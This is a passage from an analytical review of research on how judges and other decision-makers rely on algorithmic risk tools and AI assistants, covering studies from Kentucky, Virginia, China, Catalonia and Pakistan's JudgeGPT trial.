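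Conversely, a judge who releases someone after a tool recommends detention is more exposed to blame than if no tool existed. Albright mentions a district attorney in Milwaukee who, after a person released on low bail killed someone, faced calls for removal partly because the bail had not been consistent with the risk assessment. A recommendation to detain could therefore make a judge stricter even if the judge thought the tool useless. The duty to give reasons adds to the pressure to follow the recommendation, because only a judge who disagrees with it must give an explanation, which someone may later hold against her.

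The Kentucky results are consistent with this account but don't prove it. Albright tests and rejects one alternative, that recommendations matter only because they give judges information about risk, but others remain. Some judges may have followed the recommendation because it came from the legislature and they thought they ought to follow the law. A recommendation might also change what a judge regards as the normal decision, much as an anchor does, without any thought of blame. And because Kentucky introduced the recommendation and the duty to give a reason on the same day, the data can't show how much each contributed.

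The fading of the effect is also hard to explain if judges followed the recommendation because it gave them cover, since they had as much cover in 2016 as in 2011. Giving a reason for an override may have become easier with practice, so that by the hundredth call a judge could say "flight risk" with little effort. Albright's data end in mid-2013, so they can't show why the effect faded.

Two other American studies that Albright cites also suggest that recommendations influence decisions. Hausman (2024) found that release rates at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement fell by half after the agency's tool stopped recommending release, although the tool's predictions changed at the same time. Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) studied calculation mistakes under sentencing guidelines, an older kind of non-binding recommendation that officials work out from the facts of a case. When a mistake made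 the recommended sentence too high or too low, the actual sentence moved in the same direction. This comes closer to over-reliance than anything in Kentucky, because an arithmetical error carries no information about the defendant and a judge has no good reason to follow it.

### Virginia: why judges went easy on the young

Virginia introduced a sentencing risk tool in 2003 to keep low-risk people out of prison. It recommended diversion (a punishment other than jail or prison) for those who scored low enough. Judges were free to disregard it, and both their use of it and their opinions of risk assessment in general have varied widely.

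In a brief on the two states, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) write that the effects of such tools "depend crucially on how judges use them". Their full study of Virginia, published in 2024, supports this. The scores led judges to give shorter sentences to people with low scores and longer ones to people with high scores. These changes largely offset each other, so the tool did little to reduce incarceration overall, and Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that it reduced reoffending. As in Kentucky, the tool's influence declined over time.

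Part of the explanation is which recommendations judges rejected. Young people reoffend more often than older people, so youth raises a person's risk score. But courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider young offenders less blameworthy. Virginia's judges continued to do so, systematically giving young defendants lighter sentences than their risk scores implied and thereby setting aside one of the tool's most informative inputs.

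Not every override is under-reliance. A judge can accept that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend and still think a long sentence is undeserved. If researchers assess judges only on reoffending, they will count the lenient sentence as a prediction error.

Judges who are free to depart from the tool's recommendation can act on prejudice as well as on their view of what a defendant deserves. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that marital status, employment and race also predicted departures in Virginia. Black defendants received longer sentences relative to the recommendation, which they read as a possible sign of bias against an out-group.

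Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the diversion recommendations. Fewer low-risk people would have gone to prison, as the legislature intended, and sentences would have been shorter, but reoffending would have been slightly higher. They assumed that the people whom judges imprisoned would have reoffended at the same rate as people with the same score whom judges released. If judges had used facts missing from the score to identify and imprison the more dangerous people, reoffending would have increased by more than the simulation showed.

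Studies of other places report somewhat more hopeful results, but they are less reliable. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a meta-analysis by Viljoen and colleagues (2019) that pooled 22 observational studies of risk tools. It found that the odds of incarceration after a tool's introduction were 0.63 times the earlier odds, which would lower a rate of 50% to about 39%. The odds of reoffending were 0.85 times as high. More than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and Viljoen's team rated the overall strength of the evidence as low.

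### Whose overrides help

In Kentucky and Virginia, judges often depart from recommendations, sometimes for reasons unrelated to prediction. This does not establish whether their departures make the predictions better or worse. A judge might correct a checklist using information it leaves out, such as a threat made during the arrest, but may equally react to something vivid and irrelevant.

A study by Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), described by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, gives grounds for pessimism. It compared bail judges with a machine-learning model and found that the judges released people with a 75% predicted risk at nearly the same rate as people with a 48% risk. The judges gave too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk people arrested for something minor and to treat low-risk people with serious charges as dangerous. Kleinberg's team also trained a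 model to imitate the judges. It did better at reducing crime than the judges did, which suggests that much of the variation between their decisions was noise.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang went a step further and graded the overrides of individual judges. A simple comparison of misconduct rates would mostly reveal who is lenient, since a judge who releases almost everyone will see more misconduct than one who releases only the safest few. They therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. Suppose a judge handles 1,000 cases and releases 700 people, of whom 140 miss court or commit an offence. Let the algorithm also release 700 people, starting with the lowest scores. If 126 of those would have missed court or offended, the judge's overrides have added 14 cases of misconduct without releasing one more person. (These numbers are invented.)

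The 126 is the hard figure to estimate, because of the same selective labels problem as in Dane County. The solution relies on courts assigning cases to bail judges more or less at random, so that strict and lenient judges receive similar defendants. The behaviour of people whom the lenient judges released then helps to estimate how those whom the strict judges detained would have behaved.

About nine judges in ten did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most judges' overrides were no better than random choices. The remaining tenth did better. To find out why, Angelova and her co-authors collected further details from the case reports, including homelessness, out-of-state addresses, aggravating circumstances and the recommendation of a pretrial officer. Adding these details to a model of the judges' decisions improved its predictions for the successful judges and worsened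 them for the others. The successful judges were much less likely to release people whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or a violent charge against an adult. The others were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of whether someone will return to court.

So the better judges seem to have used relevant facts that the algorithm lacked, while the rest reacted to facts that only looked relevant. But the better judges were only about a tenth of the 62 in the study, or about six people. One or two unusual judges could skew the results for a group that small, and some apparent differences will arise by chance when researchers examine many case details. There is much more data to show that most overrides in this setting lowered accuracy than to explain why a few judges succeeded. A court can't use either result to identify in advance which of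 its own judges it should encourage to override the algorithm.

Whether fewer overrides would help also depends on the tool. In Dane County, the algorithm's recommendations were harsher than the judge's decisions but not clearly more accurate, so there is little reason to think fewer overrides would have helped.

### China: warning the judge who departs

Chinese courts have used software with a different aim, to make similar cases end in similar judgments. One kind of system searches past judgments for cases with comparable facts and shows them to the judge. Another uses such cases to estimate the usual sentence and issues a warning if the judge's draft is far from it. In December 2022 the Supreme People's Court, China's highest court, published an opinion on AI in the courts that lists these deviation warnings among the tools of judicial management. A warning used for management can reach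 the judge's supervisors as well as the judge.

The same opinion states that AI output is for reference only, that AI may not decide cases in place of judges, and that judges bear responsibility for the result. These rules establish who has authority, but they are compatible with almost any pattern of behaviour by judges. A judge who is formally free to ignore a warning may still follow it to avoid having to explain herself to the head of her division.

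Official descriptions give more information about how widely courts have installed such systems than about what judges do with them. Zhang and Xu (2025), in *The Consistency-Acceptability Divergence of LLMs in Judicial Decision-Making*, describe the Shenzhen Intermediate Court as the first to use language models in judicial decisions on a large scale. Its system covers 85 steps in handling a case and almost all civil and commercial cases. They credit it with notable efficiency gains but say the court's management still has deep concerns. None of this measures how often Shenzhen judges accepted wrong outputs or rejected correct ones. Zhang and Xu's mainly conceptual argument is that a model can be highly consistent and still fail to win acceptance, partly because judges see enforced consistency as a threat to their independence.

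Independent evidence on how Chinese judges respond to deviation warnings is scarce, and counting the warnings would not show how they affect sentences. Suppose that past cases point to a sentence of 24 months and that the system flags any draft more than 30% above or below this figure. A judge who thinks 36 months is right, but knows roughly where the limit lies, can write 31 months and avoid a warning. The judge would then appear in the records to agree fully with past practice, even though the threat of a warning had shortened the sentence by five months. A low rate of warnings, like any agreement rate, could therefore mean either that judges had changed their sentences to avoid warnings or that they would have written much the same sentences anyway.

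A system of this kind could also reinforce its own results. If judges stay close to the usual sentence to avoid a warning, their judgments join the past cases the system draws on and make the usual sentence look even more established. A mistaken pattern would then become harder to correct, since each judge who departed from it would have to justify the departure alone.

The Kentucky rule was mild by comparison, and it pushed judges towards a policy that the legislature had openly chosen. But in both countries only judges who depart from the recommendation have to explain themselves, which discourages good overrides along with bad ones. If Angelova and her co-authors are right about most judges, this could still improve accuracy on average wherever the tool is good, but it would hurt defendants whose judges had noticed a real reason to depart from the recommendation. A court that wanted to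 keep those overrides could also ask for reasons in a random sample of cases where judges followed the recommendation. Following it would then no longer be a sure way to avoid giving an explanation, and the court would learn whether the judges who agreed had looked at the file.

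## Experiments on when and how advice is shown

A duty to give reasons makes it harder for a judge to depart from a recommendation. A court can also change when the recommendation appears and what appears beside it. Courts have hardly tested these choices, so most of the evidence comes from online and laboratory experiments, in which researchers often plant mistakes in the advice.

### Wrong advice about a defendant's guilt

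Officials in Catalonia use RisCanvi, a system that rates a prison inmate's risk of reoffending. They see the rating without first recording their own view, then confirm or change it. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, cite figures showing that officials disagree with the rating only 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the inmates it rates as high risk go on to reoffend. These figures don't establish over-reliance, because the officials may agree mostly with low ratings, and an official who changes a rating needs a second person's approval.

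Agudo and colleagues reproduced this sequence in two experiments, with deliberate errors. In the first, 150 participants from Spain each judged three defendants, one accused of homicide, one of threats and one of trespassing. For each case they read seven witness statements, which either all pointed to guilt or all pointed to innocence, though two were somewhat ambiguous. A fictitious AI then rated the probability of guilt as high or low. Its rating agreed with the witnesses in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third.

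Of the 150 participants, 76 were randomly assigned to see the AI's rating first. They confirmed or changed it, then gave their own final judgement on a new screen that no longer showed the rating. The other 74 gave their own judgement first, then saw the AI's rating and confirmed or changed it. Participants chose low, medium or high whenever they gave a judgement or changed a rating.

| | AI's rating first (76 people) | Own judgement first (74 people) |
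|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: own judgement correct | 36.8% | 66.2% |
| AI wrong: correct when confirming or changing the rating | 34.2% | 43.2% |
| AI wrong: accepted its rating | 19.7% | 13.5% |
| AI right: own judgement correct in both cases | 63.2% | 35.1% |

The top row compares people who had already seen the wrong rating with people who had not, so it measures the harm that wrong advice does. The effect size, Cramér's V, was 0.29 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1. The next row shows whether judging first protects people once they see the advice. The gap there was smaller, at nine percentage points, and chance could explain it (V = 0.09). Of the 74 people who judged first, 49 were right before they saw the AI's rating and 32 were right afterwards, so at least 17 changed a right answer to a wrong one.

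Only 10 of the 74 accepted the AI's rating. The remaining 32 must have chosen "medium", the only option left. A log that recorded only whether people confirmed the AI's rating would count these 32 as overrides, even though many had probably moved halfway towards a wrong answer.

In the second experiment, 260 Spanish speakers from several countries judged nine cases, and the AI was wrong in three of them. The researchers dropped the ambiguous statements and asked participants for their own judgement on a scale from 0 to 100. When the witnesses pointed to innocence and the AI to guilt, people who had not yet seen the rating put the probability of guilt at 18 on average, and people who had seen it put it at 28. When the witnesses pointed to guilt and the AI to innocence, the averages were 80 and 71. Both gaps are about half a standard deviation (d = 0.53 and 0.48), a medium-sized effect in cases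 the researchers had deliberately made easy.

The advantage disappeared again once both groups could see the rating. Among those who had judged first, 31.3% got all three of these cases right, compared with 29.5% of the others.

Agudo and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that correct advice is less beneficial than it may seem. Correct advice helped considerably in the first experiment. In the second, it moved people two to four points in the right direction, and the overall statistical test was significant (p = 0.022), although neither of the separate comparisons was. Easy cases also leave correct advice little room to help.

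An early rating can pull a judge's own assessment toward it, which is called anchoring, and can also lead her to notice the facts that fit it as she reads. Agudo's participants had all read the testimony before they saw the AI's rating, so the experiments mainly measure anchoring. A judge who finds a score at the front of the file is open to both effects, so the order may matter more for her than the experiments suggest.

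Only 12 of the 150 participants in the first experiment reported any work or study in the field of justice. Agudo and colleagues defend the use of lay people by citing Green and Chen (2021), which they read as showing that lay people and professionals behave alike, but one citation is limited support for that assumption. Judges weigh testimony for a living, give reasons and face appeals, all of which may make them harder to sway. They also decide far more than nine cases, often in a hurry. The experiments show that a wrong rating can lead people to discount clear testimony, but the size of the effect could be quite different for judges.

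No published experiment appears to have tested a forced first judgement, a delay, advice on request, explanations, confidence displays or warnings with professional judges or arbitrators, although training has been tested with them.

### A first judgement on the record

If the software withholds its advice until the judge has entered a provisional decision, she has to work through the case before she can rely on the advice. The provisional decision also records what she would have decided without it, which the court would otherwise not know.

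In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues tested this idea with 199 online participants, who had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a dish and replace it with something similar. They compared three cognitive forcing functions, which are designs that interrupt quick acceptance of advice, with two ordinary displays of AI explanations and with no AI. According to Agudo and colleagues' summary of the results, people who decided before seeing wrong advice performed better and accepted it less often than those who saw it first. Every group that received wrong advice showed some automation bias.

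Green and Chen found a similar result in 2019 on a task closer to a bail judge's. Their online participants estimated, from 0 to 100, the chance that a defendant would miss court or be arrested before trial. Participants were most accurate when they made an estimate, saw the algorithm's figure and then estimated again. They were less accurate when they saw the figure first or didn't see one at all.

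These results may differ from Agudo's, where judging first gave no clear protection, because the studies measured different things. Green and Chen measured accuracy over all cases, while Agudo and colleagues looked separately at those where the advice was wrong. Having to judge first could improve average accuracy by helping people combine their own view with mostly sound advice, but still not protect them when the advice is wrong, so the defendants in those cases would not benefit.

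*AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots that reviews this research, cites a study with 373 participants in a neighbouring field, psychiatric violence-risk decisions. Three forcing designs did not reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused. They did particularly badly with people who score low on need for cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking.

Recording a provisional answer before seeing the AI's takes extra time. This may be only a few seconds for a bail decision, but to give an honest first judgement before seeing a draft award, an arbitrator has to read the file and decide the case, which is most of the work the draft was supposed to save. An arbitrator could perhaps record a provisional view only on the main issues, such as who breached the contract and roughly what the loss was, but nobody seems to have tested this.

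People who have already committed to an answer may also stick to it despite good advice. In an experiment reported in *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance* (Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi, 2019), participants first predicted whether defendants would reoffend, then saw a computer's prediction and could revise their own. They changed their predictions in only a minority of cases. They knew that the computer was right 68% of the time, so they may have had reasonable doubts about its advice, been influenced by having answered first, or both.

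Agudo and colleagues would go further and have the AI check the human's decision. The human would decide first, the AI would then flag possible errors, and a separate auditor or committee would examine the disagreements. Because a third person would see both answers, wrong advice could not change the first decision unnoticed. A court short of judges may not have anyone to fill that role.

### Delay and advice on request

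In Buçinca and colleagues' other two forcing designs, participants either had to wait for the advice or saw it only if they asked. Waiting gives people time to form their own view, though they may not use it for that. Showing advice only on request lets someone who finds a case easy decide it without being anchored by the advice.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted writing, notes that participants in earlier research often found the most effective designs frustrating, complex or cumbersome. A delay also takes the same time whether the advice is right or wrong. With a one-minute wait per case, a judge who hears 60 bail cases a day would lose an hour, most of it on recommendations she would have accepted anyway.

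Advice on request relies on people knowing when they need help, and someone who is confidently wrong won't ask. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, tested an algorithm that offers advice only when it predicts that the advice will improve the person's decision. In their large experiment, this led to better decisions than showing advice every time. But a judge using such a system may take the absence of advice as approval of her decision and check it less carefully, which is how errors of omission arise.

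Forced delay is based on the assumption that haste makes over-reliance worse. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested this with 28 pathology professionals, most of whom had over 15 years of experience. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. In each round, they had only ten seconds per image for half the images. The AI was a working model, and the researchers did not plant its errors.

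The AI reduced the average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. Whether an estimate falls above or below 25% can affect treatment. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, someone followed the AI from the right side of that threshold to the wrong one, and in another 29 someone followed it from the wrong side to the right one. Harmful switches therefore slightly outnumbered helpful ones, even though the average error fell.

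There were 19 harmful switches with the time limit and 19 without, but time pressure raised the average error in those cases from 19 to 28 points. Reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54 on a measure similar to the weight of advice. More experienced participants relied less on the advice.

Any conclusion about severity rests on only nineteen cases. No group repeated the task without AI, and people rarely give the same estimate twice, so some of the 38 switches might have happened anyway. The evidence that reliance rises under time pressure is stronger (p = 0.017). It suggests that if a court buys a tool to speed up its work and then raises each judge's caseload, its judges will rely more on the tool's output.

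### Explanations that are quicker to check than to replace

*AI Watchdog* notes that explanations can make people more likely to accept wrong recommendations, presumably because a plausible reason makes the answer look sound. Explanations are meant to help judges catch wrong answers by showing why the model reached its result. The pooled analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, described below, found no significant benefit from adding them.

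The most useful result comes from five studies with 731 participants, also cited in *AI Watchdog*. Explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem from scratch. A person reviewing an answer can accept it, check it or work out her own. If checking takes nearly as long as working out her own, the explanation gives her no new reason to check, and accepting is still by far the easiest option.

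Software might give an arbitrator two kinds of explanation, one much easier to check than the other. Suppose a draft award finds that a builder finished 40 days late. If the reason given is that, on all the evidence, the owner's witnesses are more credible, she would have to reread the testimony to check it. If the draft instead cites the completion date in the contract and the dated handover certificate, she can open both documents and count the days between the dates. But she could still miss a third document that extended the deadline.

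Breaking an answer into parts may help for the same reason. In one study cited in *AI Watchdog*, people were better at verifying and steering an AI's data analysis when they could see and edit its separate subgoals and assumptions. A damages calculation would suit this approach well because each item has its own figure and evidence. Showing only part of the solution worked less well than showing all of it, but still reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation.

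### Stated confidence and neglected advice

A tool can also display a confidence level with each recommendation, so that the judge relies on it when confidence is high and examines the case more closely when confidence is low. This requires the confidence levels to be accurate, and even then the judge can miss many mistakes. Suppose a tool gives 1,000 recommendations. It marks 900 as high-confidence, of which 95% are right, and 100 as low-confidence, of which 60% are right. There are then 45 mistakes in the first group and 40 in the second, so a judge who examines only the low-confidence cases will miss 45 of the 85 mistakes.

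In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) ran an online fact-checking experiment in which participants put in less effort when the AI was confident. Saving effort this way may be sensible where a mistake does little harm, but it is harder to defend where each party is entitled to the arbitrator's own judgement.

The same participants also gave the AI's predictions too little weight. In an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, one of the researchers says this can happen because people overrate their own information or underrate the AI's. In the fact-checking experiment, most of the problem came from participants overrating their own information. Showing them the AI's confidence doesn't directly correct this, because it only gives them information about the AI.

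Putting a human and an AI together has often disappointed, partly because people neglect good advice. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two, human or AI, working alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks where people had to decide something rather than create something. The experiments used much weaker systems than today's, so the comparison may have shifted since.

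Later work found the same difficulty among professionals. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) gave radiologists AI predictions, background information about the patient, or both. The background information improved their performance, but on average the AI predictions did not. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they already knew.

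The second error could easily arise in court. A judge reads that a defendant has missed three court dates and concludes that he is risky. She then sees a high risk score and becomes more certain. But the score is high largely because of the same three missed dates, so she has counted them twice. Showing her that the tool is "90% confident" would make this worse. Showing her which facts produced the score would help more, since she could then tell how much of it was new to her.

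### Warnings and training

A warning is the easiest remedy to add, and its wording can matter. *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, by Vicente and Matute, reports three experiments set in medicine that tested whether warnings reduce the harm a biased AI does to people's decisions. One experiment gave participants the AI's error rate in two equivalent forms, such as "wrong 10% of the time" and "right 90% of the time". Emphasizing the risk of error worked better than emphasizing accuracy.

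Max Planck Law's *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations* describes a test of the warnings that Wisconsin's highest court requires on risk reports. The warnings changed the 878 lay participants' risk estimates but not their bail decisions. This limits their value to a court, since they are supposed to improve bail decisions. An effective warning could also lead people to reject more good recommendations along with the bad, if it lowers trust in all of them equally.

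Training is supposed to do better by teaching people which errors to expect, but evidence from medicine gives reason for some caution. In *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019) gave physicians a debiasing exercise before a simulated diagnosis, with no AI involved. The physicians thought the exercise had worked, but it did not make their diagnoses more accurate. A court that evaluated its training by asking judges whether they found it useful could also wrongly conclude that it had worked.

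Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, found that targeted training made Pakistani judges more likely to adopt an AI assistant. Encouraging adoption is a different aim from teaching judges to catch the assistant's errors.

### Harsh errors, stereotypes and the work of correction

Reviewers may notice some kinds of error and miss others. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, studied this with 1,339 Greek schoolteachers, using a task from their profession, marking a pupil's work. Each teacher saw one exercise with a checklist showing which of its five answers were correct, along with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. For some teachers, four answers were correct and the fair mark was 8, so the suggestion was too harsh. For the others, one answer was correct and the fair mark was 2, so the suggestion was too lenient. The researchers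 told each teacher, at random, that the suggestion came from either a colleague or an AI.

They then measured how far each teacher's own mark was from the fair one.

| Average distance from the fair mark | Suggestion from a colleague | Suggestion from an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion too harsh | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Suggestion too lenient | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

Teachers corrected harsh marks less when they thought an AI had given them. The error left after correction was 22% larger in the estimate given in the abstract, which is adjusted for region, subject and the teachers' characteristics. The raw averages differ by 0.2 points, or about 14%. This smaller figure is also a fair estimate because the labels were randomly assigned.

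For lenient marks, the AI label made no significant difference. The interval around that estimate is wide, from 0.63 points less error with the label to 0.41 points more, so this comparison alone could not rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. A test combining both scenarios did find that the label affected harsh and lenient errors differently. Teachers also left more error uncorrected in the lenient scenario than in the harsh one, whoever had supposedly suggested the mark, so the experiment doesn't show that people are good at catching lenient mistakes.

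Goulas and colleagues think that harshness makes an AI look competent, and they attribute much of the effect to how able teachers thought it was. This explanation is less certain than the effect. According to the same paper, teachers rated the AI as less able than the human colleague in both scenarios, though by a smaller margin when the mark was harsh, and they gave these ratings after they had marked the work. Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, that "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant". The effect was clearest among teachers who were younger, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or felt confident with technology, but the differences between these groups and other teachers are uncertain. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* reports that the team is now developing training in how to oversee AI, so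 there is no evidence yet on whether it works.

If judges shared this habit, a tool that erred towards detention would do more damage than one that erred equally often towards release. That matters for a tool like the one in Dane County, which was harsher than the judge in most of their disagreements. But a mark with a checklist beside it is much simpler than a bail decision, and nobody has run the equivalent experiment with judges.

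Whether people follow advice may also depend on whom the decision concerns. In another of Green and Chen's experiments, described by Agudo and colleagues, people followed an algorithm more when it predicted high risk for a Black defendant or low risk for a white one. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, call this pattern selective adherence. In three Dutch experiments, with 605 to 1,345 participants, they found no general automation bias, because people overrode the advice when other evidence contradicted it. But participants followed advice more readily when it matched an ethnic stereotype, and this was equally true of advice from a human expert.

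The selective pattern came from an experiment with members of the public, though it is sometimes reported as a finding about civil servants. It did not appear when the researchers repeated the experiment with 1,345 civil servants. They ran that second experiment shortly after a national scandal in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm to police childcare benefits, and they suspect the scandal had made officials more cautious. If so, awareness of a specific danger can help, though how long the effect would last is unclear.

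People can also adopt an AI's biases. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants chose whom to interview from a short list that included equally qualified candidates of different races. Their choices moved with the bias in the AI's recommendations. Judges are supposed to catch this kind of error by overriding the tool, but an agreement rate doesn't show whether they override it as readily for one group of defendants as for another.

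Finally, over-reliance depends partly on how much work it takes to disagree. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 online participants to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Some only had to flag a wrong figure, while others also had to supply the right one. The extra step made people more likely to accept wrong figures. Bonus payments for good performance had no consistent effect. Participants' attitude to AI was the best predictor of accuracy, with sceptics catching more errors than people who favoured automation.

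The extra step in that experiment took a few moments, but an arbitrator who rejects the central finding of a draft award may have to rewrite its reasons and recalculate the damages, while accepting the draft takes only a signature. Software could reduce this imbalance by letting her mark a passage as wrong immediately and redraft it later, or by producing a second draft that follows her finding. She would be just as tempted to accept the second draft, but it would start from her own decision.

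## Assistants for research and checking: JudgeGPT in Pakistan and a default-judgment tool in California

A risk tool gives the judge the same kind of output in every case, but she chooses what to ask a research assistant, so it may correct her grammar in one case and suggest the outcome in the next. Her request largely determines how easily she can check the output.

JudgeGPT, a chatbot for Pakistan's trial courts, has had the largest test of any such assistant. Those courts had about 1.86 million pending cases in 2024, and Pakistan has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people. Mehmood and colleagues built the tool with the country's Federal Judicial Academy and tested it with about half of all trial judges.

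### How JudgeGPT answers a question

JudgeGPT runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 models and uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents and passes the results to the model along with the user's question. The collection contains 128,292 judgments and 943 statutes, split into passages of roughly 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The system produces an answer in four steps.

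1. The judge types a request, and the software turns it into search terms.
2. A keyword search ranks the passages by how well their words match and picks the best ten.
3. The software adds these passages to the request, together with hidden instructions to cite only the cases provided.
4. The model writes an answer with footnotes. The judge can open a footnote and read the source.

This makes an invented citation less likely and easier to catch, but the answer can still be wrong. A keyword search can miss a leading case that uses different words, and a footnote to a real judgment doesn't show whether a later court overruled it. Pakistan's Supreme Court has told judges to verify the references themselves.

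### Three arms and two lotteries

The trial enrolled 1,559 judges from 118 district courts and had three arms. The targeted arm received access to JudgeGPT and six 90-minute evening lectures on how to use it and check its answers. The generic arm received access and a general course on technology and law. The control arm took the general course without access.

*Courts of Tomorrow Experimental Design* (2024), the trial's registered plan, describes two randomizations, though Mehmood and colleagues mostly analyze them as one. In February 2024 the researchers randomly assigned 979 judges to an early or a late group, both of which would take the targeted course. Another 580 judges then asked to join, and in October the researchers randomly assigned each of them to one of the three arms.

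| Lottery | Judges | Course | Access to JudgeGPT | Start of course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 487 | Targeted | Yes | Early 2024 |
| First | 492 | Targeted | Yes | September 2024 |
| Second | 218 | Targeted | Yes | February 2025 |
| Second | 180 | Generic | Yes | February 2025 |
| Second | 182 | Generic | No | February 2025 |

About 82% of the targeted arm therefore came from a lottery that had no control arm. The judges who signed up first differed somewhat from those who signed up later, reporting heavier workloads and more confidence in their legal research. Comparing the targeted and control arms largely means comparing early applicants with late ones, although the researchers adjust for several characteristics. The second lottery allows a cleaner comparison, but with far fewer judges.

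Judges who took the targeted course used the tool much more. Forty weeks after getting access, they had logged in nearly 60 times on average and sent more than 200 prompts, compared with about 20 logins and fewer than 50 prompts in the generic arm. Some of the extra use came from five course assignments that required AI, but the gap kept widening long after the course ended. The number of active JudgeGPT users later fell from 692 in March 2025 to 234 in May 2026, when there were 1,531 accounts.

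Even in the control arm, 55% of judges said in the follow-up survey that they used generative AI in their work at least once or twice a week. The share was about 13 percentage points higher in the targeted arm. Among judges from the second lottery alone, the difference was about 8 points, which could be due to chance.

### The 6.3% rise in resolved cases

Pakistan's court statistics count resolved cases by district, not by judge, and were available only through 2024. Only the early group of 487 judges had used JudgeGPT for most of that year. The researchers therefore calculated the share of each district's judges in this group, then compared changes in the number of resolved cases between districts with larger and smaller shares. An increase in the share from zero to the median of 20% was associated with 1,848 more resolved cases a year, or 6.3% of the district average of about 29,200.

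The 6.3% therefore applies to access combined with targeted training and is not a difference between the trial's arms. The researchers have no comparable estimate for judges who received access with the generic course.

The randomization also supports it less strongly than readers may assume. The lottery decided which applicants went first, but not how many judges in a district applied. A district with many keen applicants might have sped up in 2024 anyway. Mehmood and colleagues found no significant differences between districts beforehand, which is somewhat reassuring, but their main estimates don't adjust for the number of applicants.

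The size of the effect is harder to believe than its direction. The researchers calculate that each trained judge resolved about 462 more cases a year, which comes to roughly 225,000 for all 487. JudgeGPT users sent a total of 173,740 prompts between March and December 2024. For the tool alone to explain the effect, each prompt would have had to produce more than one additional resolved case on average, including the prompts that only asked it to fix grammar. The course may have taught judges habits that helped them without the tool, and colleagues may have copied those habits, but an effect this large probably has other causes too.

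The paper's summary statistics also list an unexplained maximum of 48 for the share of trained judges, which can't exceed 1. If the regression used such values, a few very large districts could account for the result. However, the estimate stayed positive when the researchers left out one region at a time. It also stayed positive when they replaced the share with the logarithm of the number of trained judges, though it was then only marginally significant with all controls included.

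### What the quality measures could detect

The researchers looked at appeals to check whether the additional decisions were sound. There were about 19 appeals per 1,000 resolved cases, and this rate fell by less than 1% when the share of trained judges rose by 20 percentage points. But an appeal shows only that a party was dissatisfied enough to continue, and the figures leave out people who don't notice a legal error or can't afford to fight it. It will take years to find out whether higher courts reverse more of these decisions.

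The more direct measure used judgments that the judges submitted through the course. GPT-5-mini, another OpenAI model, compared judgments that the same judge wrote before and after the course. It assessed their clarity, presentation of facts, legal reasoning and overall quality, and chose the better one. It chose the later judgment in about 59% of comparisons in the targeted arm and 42% in the control arm. This analysis covered only 259 judges, and the difference was borderline statistically significant.

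To validate the measure, two Pakistani lawyers independently rated 90 pairs of judgments without knowing which came first. Excluding ties, they agreed with each other 73.0% of the time and with GPT 70.6% of the time. GPT's ratings therefore resemble those of a lawyer comparing two judgments side by side, but this doesn't show that they measure legal correctness.

Suppose JudgeGPT gives a judge a three-year time limit for a claim when the correct limit is one year. She relies on it and writes a clear, well-organized judgment allowing a claim she should have dismissed. GPT-5-mini had the text of her judgment but no case file or answer key, so it could easily have ranked this judgment above her earlier work. A lawyer who happened to know the rule might have noticed the error, but neither the lawyers nor the model was asked to look up the law.

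The other text measures would not have caught the error either. One was a readability index, and another counted references to statutes and precedents, so a hallucinated authority would have raised the score. The quality measures could probably have detected a general decline in writing or reasoning, but they could not reliably detect over-reliance on a wrong legal answer.

### What judges asked for

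The table shows what 805 judges asked the tool to do. A language model sorted the prompts in their chat logs by kind of task, and each figure is the average share across judges.

| Task | Average share |
|---|---|
| Open legal questions, such as what a rule means | 39.7% |
| Improving text the judge had written | 16.7% |
| Writing new text | 15.2% |
| Finding statutes or cases | 11.8% |
| Suggesting the decision in a particular case | 7.8% |
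| Summarizing or answering questions about a document | 4.2% |

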